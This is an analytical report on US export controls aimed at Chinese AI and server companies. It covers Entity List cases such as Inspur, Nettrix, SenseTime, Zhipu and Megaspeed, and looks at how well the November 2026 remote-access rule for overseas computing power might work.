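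Inspur also changed its address. An Entity List entry gives a company's addresses as well as its name, and exporters check both. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation from September 2026, found that Inspur registered its main business at another building in Jinan days after the 2023 listing. A security guard there told a reporter that few people worked in the office and that Inspur was really based at the industrial park down the street.

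On March 25, 2025, BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries, including the publicly traded one, and accused them in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) of helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use. It set a policy of denial for their licence applications, which is stricter than the usual presumption of denial, and applied the foreign direct product rule to them. Goods already on their way could still arrive under the old terms before April 24.

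Inspur Electronic Information's accounts give a rough picture of the subsidiary before and after the listing. Its first-quarter report, *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), covers a period that ended six days after BIS acted. Quartr's *Inspur Electronic Information Industry (000977) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives revenue for the full year. Subtracting first-quarter revenue from the full-year figure gives revenue for the remaining nine months, all of which came after the listing.

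| Period | Revenue in 2024, billion yuan | Revenue in 2025, billion yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 17.7 | 46.9 | 165% |
| April to December | about 97 | about 118 | about 21% |
| Full year | about 115 | 164.8 | 43% |

Growth slowed sharply after the listing, but revenue still rose. Inspur Electronic Information (2026) told shareholders that all its lines of business had kept growing. The listing may explain part of the slowdown. Customers who expected new restrictions may also have ordered early, shifting sales into the first quarter from later in the year. Nvidia also could not sell its H20 chip in China for part of 2025, until the White House reversed its position that summer (Mint, *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*). That ban affected unlisted server makers too, so a fair test of the listing's effect would need their quarterly figures.

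Profit grew by only about 5 percent over the year. Margins were already shrinking before the listing, since first-quarter profit rose by 53 percent while revenue rose by 165 percent, so the cost of finding new suppliers may not fully explain the slow growth.

### The companies the 2025 listing did not reach

Inspur also does some of its business through a California subsidiary, Inspur Systems, which became Aivres after the 2023 listing. Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. IEIT Systems is another name for Inspur Electronic Information, which BIS has listed. Aivres is not listed, and because it is a US company, neither the list nor the Affiliates Rule covers it.

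The New York Times found from trade records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and related equipment. The buyers included data centres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies. If Inspur Electronic Information's accounts include Aivres, as they normally would for a subsidiary, part of its reported growth came from a company that the listing did not cover.

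The shipments may have been legal. IBTimes UK notes that the records do not establish an illegal transfer of restricted processors to China, and Chinese companies could use the chips remotely without importing them. Aivres would break the rules if it bought on behalf of a listed parent. Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told The New York Times that Aivres had the same servers, employees and offices in the United States as Inspur. Federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's business, but the newspaper could not establish how far the inquiry had progressed. In November 2026 Nvidia still described Aivres as an "elite" partner, its highest tier, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*.

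A newer company, Maginfra, may be buying for Inspur inside China. It is government-owned, began business in 2025 and has offices down the street from Inspur's headquarters. In six months it imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia. More than 1,500 of them were priced like high-end AI machines, though the customs entries do not describe the chips inside. The Malaysian electronics firm that supplied Maginfra also deals with Inspur companies in four places.

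Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but The New York Times found indirect ones. The legal representative of Maginfra's parent has held posts at companies affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners, and people who had worked for Inspur filed many of Maginfra's patents. In 2026 the US government approved Maginfra for a licence to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which are less powerful than Blackwells. If Maginfra is a stand-in for Inspur, US officials have approved sales to it that they would deny to Inspur under their own policy.

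### Sugon and the founding of Nettrix

Inspur already had subsidiaries when BIS listed it, whereas executives of another server maker, Sugon, built a new company. BIS listed Sugon in June 2019 for building supercomputers used by the Chinese military. Asia Times traced what followed up to 2023, partly from company filings, and BIS published the 2025 listing itself:

- **July 2019:** Sugon sold its entire 30 percent stake in Suma, a server manufacturer. The legal representative of the buyer was Nie Hua, who had been Sugon's senior vice-president when it went public in 2014.
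- **December 2019:** Qin Xiaoning, a Sugon vice-president, led about 200 former Sugon employees to found Nettrix.
- **December 2022:** Nettrix had partnerships with more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia.
- **2023:** Nettrix became China's third-largest supplier of servers built around graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI developers use. Only Inspur and a company called H3C were larger.
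- **March 2025:** BIS listed Nettrix, two Suma companies and a fourth manufacturer for helping to develop China's fastest supercomputers and for manufacturing for Sugon.

According to Asia Times, Sugon brought in state-owned customers, Suma built the servers and Nettrix supplied the foreign chips. Nettrix denies that it helped Sugon bypass US sanctions and says its sales broke no rules. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding relationship with it.

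If Sugon's statement is true, an ownership test would not have covered Nettrix, however low the threshold. Nettrix has never published its list of shareholders. The companies were connected through their people. Qin, Nie and Sugon's former president were also partners in an investment firm that owned 12.86 percent of the Chinese chip designer Hygon. An exporter could have found some of this in public filings, but the founders' past employment at a listed company did not make sales to their new company illegal under the rules at the time.

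The earlier model of replacement suggests that this delay may have caused little disruption. Nettrix started six months after the Sugon listing, and BIS listed it 63 months later, so the group lacked a replacement for about 9 percent of the time between the two listings. Tom's Hardware reports that Nettrix took another six months to become one of the largest Chinese makers of AI servers. Counting those months as disruption raises the share to 17 percent. Neither figure measures how many fewer servers military customers received, and Sugon could have had parts in stock.

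The listing did do Sugon some harm. The company says it laid off hundreds of employees afterward, though some of them presumably joined Nettrix. It also gradually moved to processors from Hygon and another Chinese designer, Loongson. At first that probably meant redesigning products around chips its customers knew less well, but it eventually made Sugon less vulnerable to further US restrictions.

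Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary at the time, blamed gaps in enforcement on limited resources; BIS had an annual budget of $191 million. More money would help officials find replacement companies sooner, but in this case they had evidence of a connection almost four years before they acted on it. Asia Times noted that a 2021 Sugon marketing brochure had mentioned Nettrix.

### SenseTime and the listings of 2019

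AI developers need fewer physical parts than server makers do, so one might expect a listing to hurt them less. In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese companies and government agencies that it accused of taking part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang (Fortune, 2019). They included SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial recognition software, and iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition. These listings were made on human rights grounds but imposed the same licence requirement as weapons-related ones.

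By May 2020 The Wire China (2020) judged that the listing had affected SenseTime less than readers might think. Later that year BIS narrowed the listing from SenseTime to Beijing SenseTime, one of its subsidiaries. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed then advised SenseTime that the restrictions did not cover the rest of the group.

When SenseTime prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong in August 2021, it told investors in its prospectus that its sanctions listing had caused no "material adverse impact" on the business, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2021). SenseTime used identical words to describe the main business of its Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing companies, which was selling software and related services. The Shanghai company could therefore plausibly order an American component that the Beijing company could not.

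The Beijing company, however, owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material to its business. The copyright notice on the group's website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021 and Shanghai SenseTime by the day of the filing. The change may have been routine, but it removed the listed name from the place where a cautious supplier would look first.

A company selling shares has a reason to play down its problems, although investors can sue over a false prospectus. According to Fortune (2021), SenseTime also warned in the same filing that it might not be able to compete in certain business lines if it stayed on the list for a long time. The two statements are compatible if SenseTime had stockpiles, other suppliers or subsidiaries that were not on the list, and these could cover its needs for a few years but not indefinitely.

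The restriction that visibly interrupted SenseTime's plans came from the US Treasury, which in December 2021 banned Americans from investing in the company. SenseTime postponed its share sale, according to Fortune (2021). In its *AMENDMENTS TO THE PROSPECTUS*, SenseTime argued for another narrow reading. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary with no publicly traded shares, and the company's lawyers concluded that the ban covered only that subsidiary's securities.

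SenseTime went ahead with the share sale later that month without American investors. AVCJ reported that commitments from large investors who agreed to buy in advance rose from $450 million to $511.6 million, because two firms controlled by Shanghai government bodies made up for others that had dropped out. The largest investor was a fund under China's central government. As with Russia's help for its strategic firms after 2014, state money let the sale proceed but could not have replaced a chip that SenseTime was unable to buy.

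SenseTime's experience is a poor guide to Megvii's or iFlytek's. BIS had narrowed SenseTime's entry, so the company's lawyers could argue that only one subsidiary was restricted. A developer without that advantage might have lost more.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

In 2025 BIS began listing developers of large language models. In January it listed Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, and its subsidiaries for allegedly aiding China's military modernisation. SenseTime had argued that the rest of its group was still free to buy, but Zhipu could not argue this because its subsidiaries were listed too. Zhipu responded that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

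Zhipu prospered in the 18 months after its export-control listing. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, an open model that it said could run on only eight Nvidia H20 processors, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, Zixuan Li, a director at the company, credits GLM-4.5 and its successor GLM-4.6 with making the company famous. The export-control listing did not cut Zhipu off from capital either. It raised about HK$4.35 billion when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and another HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in a later share placing, according to Conventus Law.

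The success of GLM-4.5 shows that the listing did not quickly stop Zhipu from making competitive models. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, goes too far in treating that success as proof that US export restrictions are counterproductive. Eight chips are enough to run a copy of the model, but training it would have taken far more computing power. The model's quality also doesn't show what Zhipu could have built with unrestricted access to American hardware.

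Chip shortages also affected developers that BIS had not listed. Moonshot, another Beijing developer, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 and then acknowledged users' complaints that the service was very slow. Mint suggests that shortages help explain why Chinese developers publish their models so often. If a developer lacks the chips to serve its customers, an American hosting company can run the published model for them. Listed developers can also publish models for others to host, because the Entity List does not stop anyone from downloading them.

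BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on March 25, 2025, the same day as the Inspur subsidiaries. It accused the academy, a non-profit research institute, of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. It also listed Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology on the same grounds, and its entries for the two organisations include addresses on the same floor of one building. The academy said it was shocked and demanded that the United States withdraw the decision, BusinessLIVE reported.

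Because a non-profit institute has no sales to lose, any harm from a listing would show up as smaller training runs, cancelled projects or researchers leaving for better-equipped laboratories. An outsider could compare the size and number of its models before and after March 2025, but changes in its budget and in China's overall supply of chips would also affect the comparison.

### Why Z.ai's next model was late

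The first detailed reports of delays at a listed developer appeared in November 2026. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. The model was to have about 3 trillion parameters, the internal values a model adjusts during training. So 22 months after BIS listed Z.ai, the company was still planning a model four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter one behind GLM-5.4, which it released on November 23.

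One anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on answers produced by a more capable one. None of the sources blamed the listing. The same person said that new US limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Sources expected the interval between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if the company lost all access to computing power abroad.

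Z.ai and Moonshot might look like a natural experiment, because only one of them has a known Entity List entry.

| Restriction | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending the most advanced US chips to China | Applies | Applies |
| Entity List entry | Since January 2025 | None known |
| American developers' safeguards against distillation | Apply | Apply |
| Licence rule for large amounts of overseas computing, from November 19, 2026 | Applies | Applies |

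But the reports are not directly comparable, because Z.ai had missed a planned date, while Moonshot was forecasting what would happen if it lost all its overseas computing. The companies also started from different positions. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot relied more heavily than some other Chinese developers on data centres abroad with advanced Nvidia chips. A longer delay at Moonshot would therefore be weak evidence about whether being listed had hurt Z.ai.

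The listing may also have made the other causes of the delay more damaging. A developer that can't buy American chips has more reason to rent computing power abroad and to save computing by training on the outputs of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. When American companies then block distillation and Washington restricts overseas computing, the listed developer has fewer alternatives. Its staff would blame the delay on the latest restriction, although the earlier listing had made the company more vulnerable to it. It is equally possible that the listing made no difference, because the general ban on advanced chips would have pushed Z.ai to do the same.

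The anonymous sources may also have their own interests, since a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame American restrictions rather than its own training problems. Moonshot had denied that distillation was behind the gains in its Kimi K3 model, so the importance of distillation is also disputed.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on remote computing affect the large training runs used to build new ones. To separate the listing's effect from the effects of these measures, researchers would need to know which chips Z.ai had tried to buy since January 2025, which suppliers had refused it, and what comparable unlisted developers obtained over the same period.

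Zhipu has also been working with Huawei to build systems around Huawei's Ascend processors. If the listing made Zhipu start this work sooner, the listing could have slowed the company's progress in 2025 and still left it better prepared for the computing limits of 2026. Chan expects developers that have already adapted to domestic chips to have a head start. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If Zhipu manages to train GLM-5.5 mostly on Huawei chips, that would show it could do without American suppliers, but not how much sooner it could have finished using American chips.

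## Listing cloud compute providers: Megaspeed and the remote-access rule

Chinese developers such as Moonshot could rent American chips abroad because US export rules covered the chips but not the computing power they supply. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its rules did not apply to computing capacity sold over a network, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export took place when a company sent hardware or software code out of the country, and a foreign customer received neither by running a program on someone else's server without being able to download it.

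The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies that could not import the chips could still legally rent them in Malaysia. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew there with more than a dozen hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asia Financial's *China AI Firm Used SE Asia Data Centre to Beat Chip Curbs*. Their employer had found a data centre there through a subsidiary in Singapore and rented several hundred servers. The engineers were to train an AI model on the servers and take it back to China.

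In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If the claim is true, the companies could have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones.

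A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could rent such servers but could not freely buy them. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China, even if it takes delivery elsewhere. The requirement also covers buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The withdrawal of a later chip rule left some doubt about this until BIS settled the question in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Chinese developers therefore needed to rent the chips from a provider that had no Chinese parent and could buy them.

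### Megaspeed, from investigation to listing

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, offered this service. It started in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games company, and changed its name and owner in March 2023. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, and it had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

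US investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent some of these chips on to China, which would have broken export rules. Renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia was legal at the time. Investigators have also been examining who really owns Megaspeed, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. If its ultimate parent were Chinese, its suppliers would have needed a licence for every advanced chip they sold it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but had not charged the company when BIS listed it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

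Most of the early dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised by MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs begin their own inquiry |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US and Singapore officials visit Megaspeed and interview an executive; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
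| November 16, 2026 | BIS announces a rule on remote access to chips |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

Nvidia's "no sell" list names customers it refuses to supply, and Megaspeed was on it 17 months before BIS acted. A private refusal like this binds only the supplier that makes it and gives other companies no official name to screen for. It also makes the effect of the later listing hard to measure. Megaspeed's purchases might change little after November 2026 simply because Nvidia had already stopped selling to it in 2025, a month after officials asked for the sales records.

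Diplomacy probably explains much of the delay. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration was holding back listings of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to list Megaspeed. President Trump replied that his commerce secretary was being careful not to upset China.

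News of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive brought the case to public attention in November 2026. A Republican senator proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed, and BIS listed the company within days.

Singapore is investigating whether anyone made false declarations in the purchase of servers. The authorities concluded they had too little evidence to show that the former executive had committed an offence over the declarations, and said they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Singapore's prime minister said after the US listing that the inquiry would continue.

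### What the listing covers

The other six companies are Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata; three Malaysian subsidiaries (MSFusion, Speedmatrix and a second company called Megaspeed International); a Thai subsidiary; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* names all six. Malaysia's trade ministry counts only MSFusion and Speedmatrix as Malaysian, according to NextShark. The difference may be because an Entity List entry can give an address in a country where the company is not registered.

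While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, listing Swiftdata does not automatically cover other companies it owns, though they are barred from buying on behalf of a listed company.

The listing restricts Megaspeed's future purchases, including spare parts from the United States. The thousands of chips it already has can keep running, and customers can keep paying to use them. Malaysia may do more to interrupt that business, because Megaspeed needs data centres to house its chips. The country's trade ministry said it would advise every data centre operator there not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. This is only advice so far, and it is unclear how many operators will follow it.

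Megaspeed also has problems in Singapore. Its company secretary, who held the same post at Swiftdata, stepped down two weeks before the listing, and under Singapore law, a company cannot leave the post empty for more than six months. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address earlier that month found an interior design firm there.

### Alibaba's prepayment

Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in the CNA report. In return, it received a pledge over some of their assets. The same person said such prepayments are common between data centre companies and their customers.

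The amount comes from that one source, but company records also provide evidence of the pledge. Under an agreement of June 18, 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024.

The prepayment is close to the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's affiliates imported, which was $4.6 billion. Nobody has published Megaspeed's share of the prepayment. If most of the money went to Megaspeed, Alibaba covered most of the cost of chips that Apex could not have bought without a licence. An ownership test would miss this arrangement, because a lender with a claim on a company's equipment does not own its shares. Apex might find the pledge hard to enforce, because taking over the chips would transfer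 them to a company with a Chinese parent. Apex would probably need a licence or a permitted buyer.

Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal means to protect its rights. Diversion here means moving chips illegally to a forbidden user or place, so Apex could have rented huge amounts of computing power without it. The BIS notice cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion, but BIS did not say publicly that Apex had diverted any chips.

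The listing changes less for Apex than for Megaspeed. Apex already needed a licence for advanced chips because of its parent. It now also needs one for everything else that US export rules cover, such as ordinary servers and business software, and officials will probably refuse to grant it. The listing alone does not stop Apex from renting computing power.

### The missing Footnote 4

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, soon argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia's AI processors, because none of the seven entries carries Footnote 4. BIS uses that mark to extend an entry to certain foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan.

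BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesman, Thomas Wackman, told Eastland and Diaz that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, "even if the chips are produced outside the United States".

BIS appears to be right about the most powerful chips. An Entity List entry normally covers any item that is "subject to" US export rules. A separate foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h) of the regulations, already makes advanced Nvidia and AMD processors subject to those rules anywhere in the world. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it amended the regulations on November 19. Even without a footnote, the entry therefore covers these processors when they are made in Taiwan.

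McGuire also pointed out that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had needed a licence since that date anyway. But officials judge those applications case by case, whereas a company on the Entity List faces a presumption of denial, so listing a company makes refusal likely.

His objection is stronger for the rest of the equipment in a data centre. Tom's Hardware notes that Megaspeed may still be able to buy some slower foreign-made processors, networking chips and other equipment that fall outside US export rules. BIS had applied a foreign direct product rule to the Inspur subsidiaries it listed in 2025, so it could have done the same to Megaspeed. It is unclear whether BIS left the rule out on purpose.

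### What the remote-access rule requires

A week before the listing, BIS announced a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The rule's main provision, section 744.24, attaches a licence requirement to the chips, based on who will use them. It does not declare that renting out computing power is an export.

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips or servers if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in the regulations) include China, Russia and Iran.

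TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP for one chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, and BIS puts it below 21,000 TPP, which is consistent with this figure. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is a little more than twice as fast, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. If the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia had 300 servers with eight H100s each, they had about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit.

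An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the chips among buildings, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres, whose networks let them share resources and balance work as one. But a Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, 3,500 in all, without any operator needing a licence. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

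Lawyers' summaries also do not make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. Legal 500 describes computing power provided "to an entity", while its *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) refers to "covered entities". If the limit applies to each customer, one data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 700 H100s each.

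The ultimate-parent test is meant to trace ownership past holding companies. Apex's owner and Alibaba Group Holding, at the top of the chain, are both Cayman Islands companies. Alibaba runs its business from China, so a test based on headquarters leads there, while one based on place of incorporation would have led only to the Cayman Islands.

Suppliers are expected to find out how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier is presumed to know about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Being aware of a high probability of such use also counts as knowledge, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Jones Day also says the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for a Chinese company, so a Singapore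 firm could not avoid it by renting the chips itself and handing over only the trained model.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If an operator begins supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use counts as a transfer and may need a licence. Data centres that were already doing so on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

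The rule excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts. A Chinese shopping site or social network can keep running these systems abroad, provided the use is reported to BIS. Systems that include generative models do not qualify for the exclusion.

A second licence requirement applies to shipments of advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Earlier press reports had also named Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but the requirement does not cover them. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS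 monthly reports. An exempt American cloud company is still subject to section 744.24, so it needs a licence to supply a Chinese customer above the threshold from Malaysia.

### A class of customers instead of a list of names

Five invented buyers show how the remote-access rule and the Entity List fit together.

| Buyer of advanced chips | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Listed Megaspeed company in Thailand | Yes, because of both the listing and the country |
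| Unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, because of the country |
| Unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary in Norway | Only if it buys for a listed company or will supply Chinese customers above the threshold |
| Unlisted Alibaba subsidiary in Norway | Yes, because of its Chinese parent |
| American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | Only if it will supply Chinese customers above the threshold |

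Officials took about two years to investigate Megaspeed and agree to list it. If they had only listed Megaspeed, Alibaba could have moved its business to another operator in Malaysia. The remote-access rule requires that operator to have a licence too, even if no official has heard of it.

The rule can affect sellers that the Entity List cannot, such as Aivres, Inspur's California subsidiary. Aivres now needs a licence to ship advanced servers to a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba, because of where the servers are going and who will use them.

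The rule's breadth is also its main drawback. An Entity List entry rests on evidence about a particular company, but the remote-access rule treats a Chinese carmaker testing its designs the same as a laboratory working for the army. It also makes Megaspeed's law-abiding competitors in Singapore apply for licences to buy chips. The threshold and the recommender exclusion spare some harmless users, but BIS has to review the rest one application at a time.

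Like an ownership test, the rule can miss a front company, such as a Singapore start-up with local shareholders that secretly rents chips for a Chinese developer. The presumption of knowledge helps when a data centre will not answer questions, but a convincing lie can still deceive the supplier. BIS then needs a way to punish those responsible, and has said it may add those who evade the rule to the Entity List.

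Chinese companies can also still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. The rule doesn't cover these leases because it applies only when chips are exported, or when they change hands or are put to a new use abroad. Leasing chips that stay in the United States involves none of these, so the 2009 reasoning still applies.

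### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing the gap more directly. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would amend the 2018 export control law to let BIS require licences for remote access itself and penalise violations (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). BIS could then regulate a rental without showing that a chip had been exported or put to a new use. It would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

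The Senate had not passed the bill by late November 2026, although senators from both parties had sponsored a version of it. Other provisions on remote access may become law first. The White House added language on overseas data centres to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December congressional leaders cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but both chambers still had to vote on the package.

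A law would be harder to give up in trade talks than a BIS rule, because BIS can suspend its own rules, as it did with the Affiliates Rule after the trade truce with China. Beijing has already called the remote-access rule "economic coercion" and said it would take necessary measures in response, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

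### First effects on data centres in Asia

So far there are more forecasts than results. Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects AI-related investment in Southeast Asia to slow into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, while investors wait to learn how licensing will work. Most analysts think Malaysia will lose the most because it was the main beneficiary of the building boom. Demand from local companies and governments should support other kinds of data centre.

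Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials. Data centres there will have to check who owns their customers, and local operators need licences for chips that American competitors such as Amazon and Microsoft can import without a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The rule may shift business to American cloud companies even where no Chinese customer is involved.

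Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. On November 30 it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. The software could show that a server had moved from Malaysia to China. But a server's location does not show who is renting it, so operators will still have to check their customers.

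According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on November 12 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived. A data centre that supplies more than the threshold must obtain a licence by February 17, even if the contract was signed before the rule arrived. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese developers will keep much of their rented capacity, and officials will learn who is using it. If BIS refuses them, operators that built for Chinese customers will have to find new ones quickly.

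## How far entity-level measures could work against AI labs and cloud providers

The remote-access rule covers every Chinese customer above a threshold, whoever it is. Washington could also go much further against individual AI companies than it has so far. It has not frozen the assets of a major AI lab or threatened the banks and data centres that deal with one. The case for doing so borrows from weapons control and rests on four premises:

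- The target depends on something the listing government controls, such as chips, software or dollars.
- Suppliers can recognise the target and its affiliates.
- The target needs a long time to replace what it loses.
- The government is willing to publish the listing.

In practice, the question is how well entity-level measures could work against Chinese labs and the foreign data centres they rent from. The US government cannot put a US person on the Entity List, so it would have to use other laws to restrain an American lab.

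### What a lab or a cloud provider would lose

A cloud provider in Southeast Asia fits the first premise well. It needs American-designed chips to rent out, and later spare parts and software updates for them. A Chinese lab's dependence is harder to judge, because it already cannot legally import the best American chips.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose low-cost model startled the industry in January 2025, apparently still wanted American chips. A senior US State Department official claimed that year that it had tried to get them through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models to improve their own. If both accusations are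 true, DeepSeek was relying on American models as well as American hardware. An Entity List entry would do little about the models, since a customer who queries Claude over the internet does not receive its software.

Blocking sanctions, like those the Treasury imposed on the Russian hosting company Aeza Group in July 2025, would reach further because they also cover services and payments. They would stop a Chinese lab from renting American cloud capacity, subscribing to American models or selling its own services to American customers. They would also end a cloud provider's American repair and support contracts for chips it already has.

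A lab that earns yuan from Chinese customers and can raise money from the state, as SenseTime did, would lose less from being blocked. Blocking would hurt its foreign business first, and would slow its research only if the lab still trained on American chips or models.

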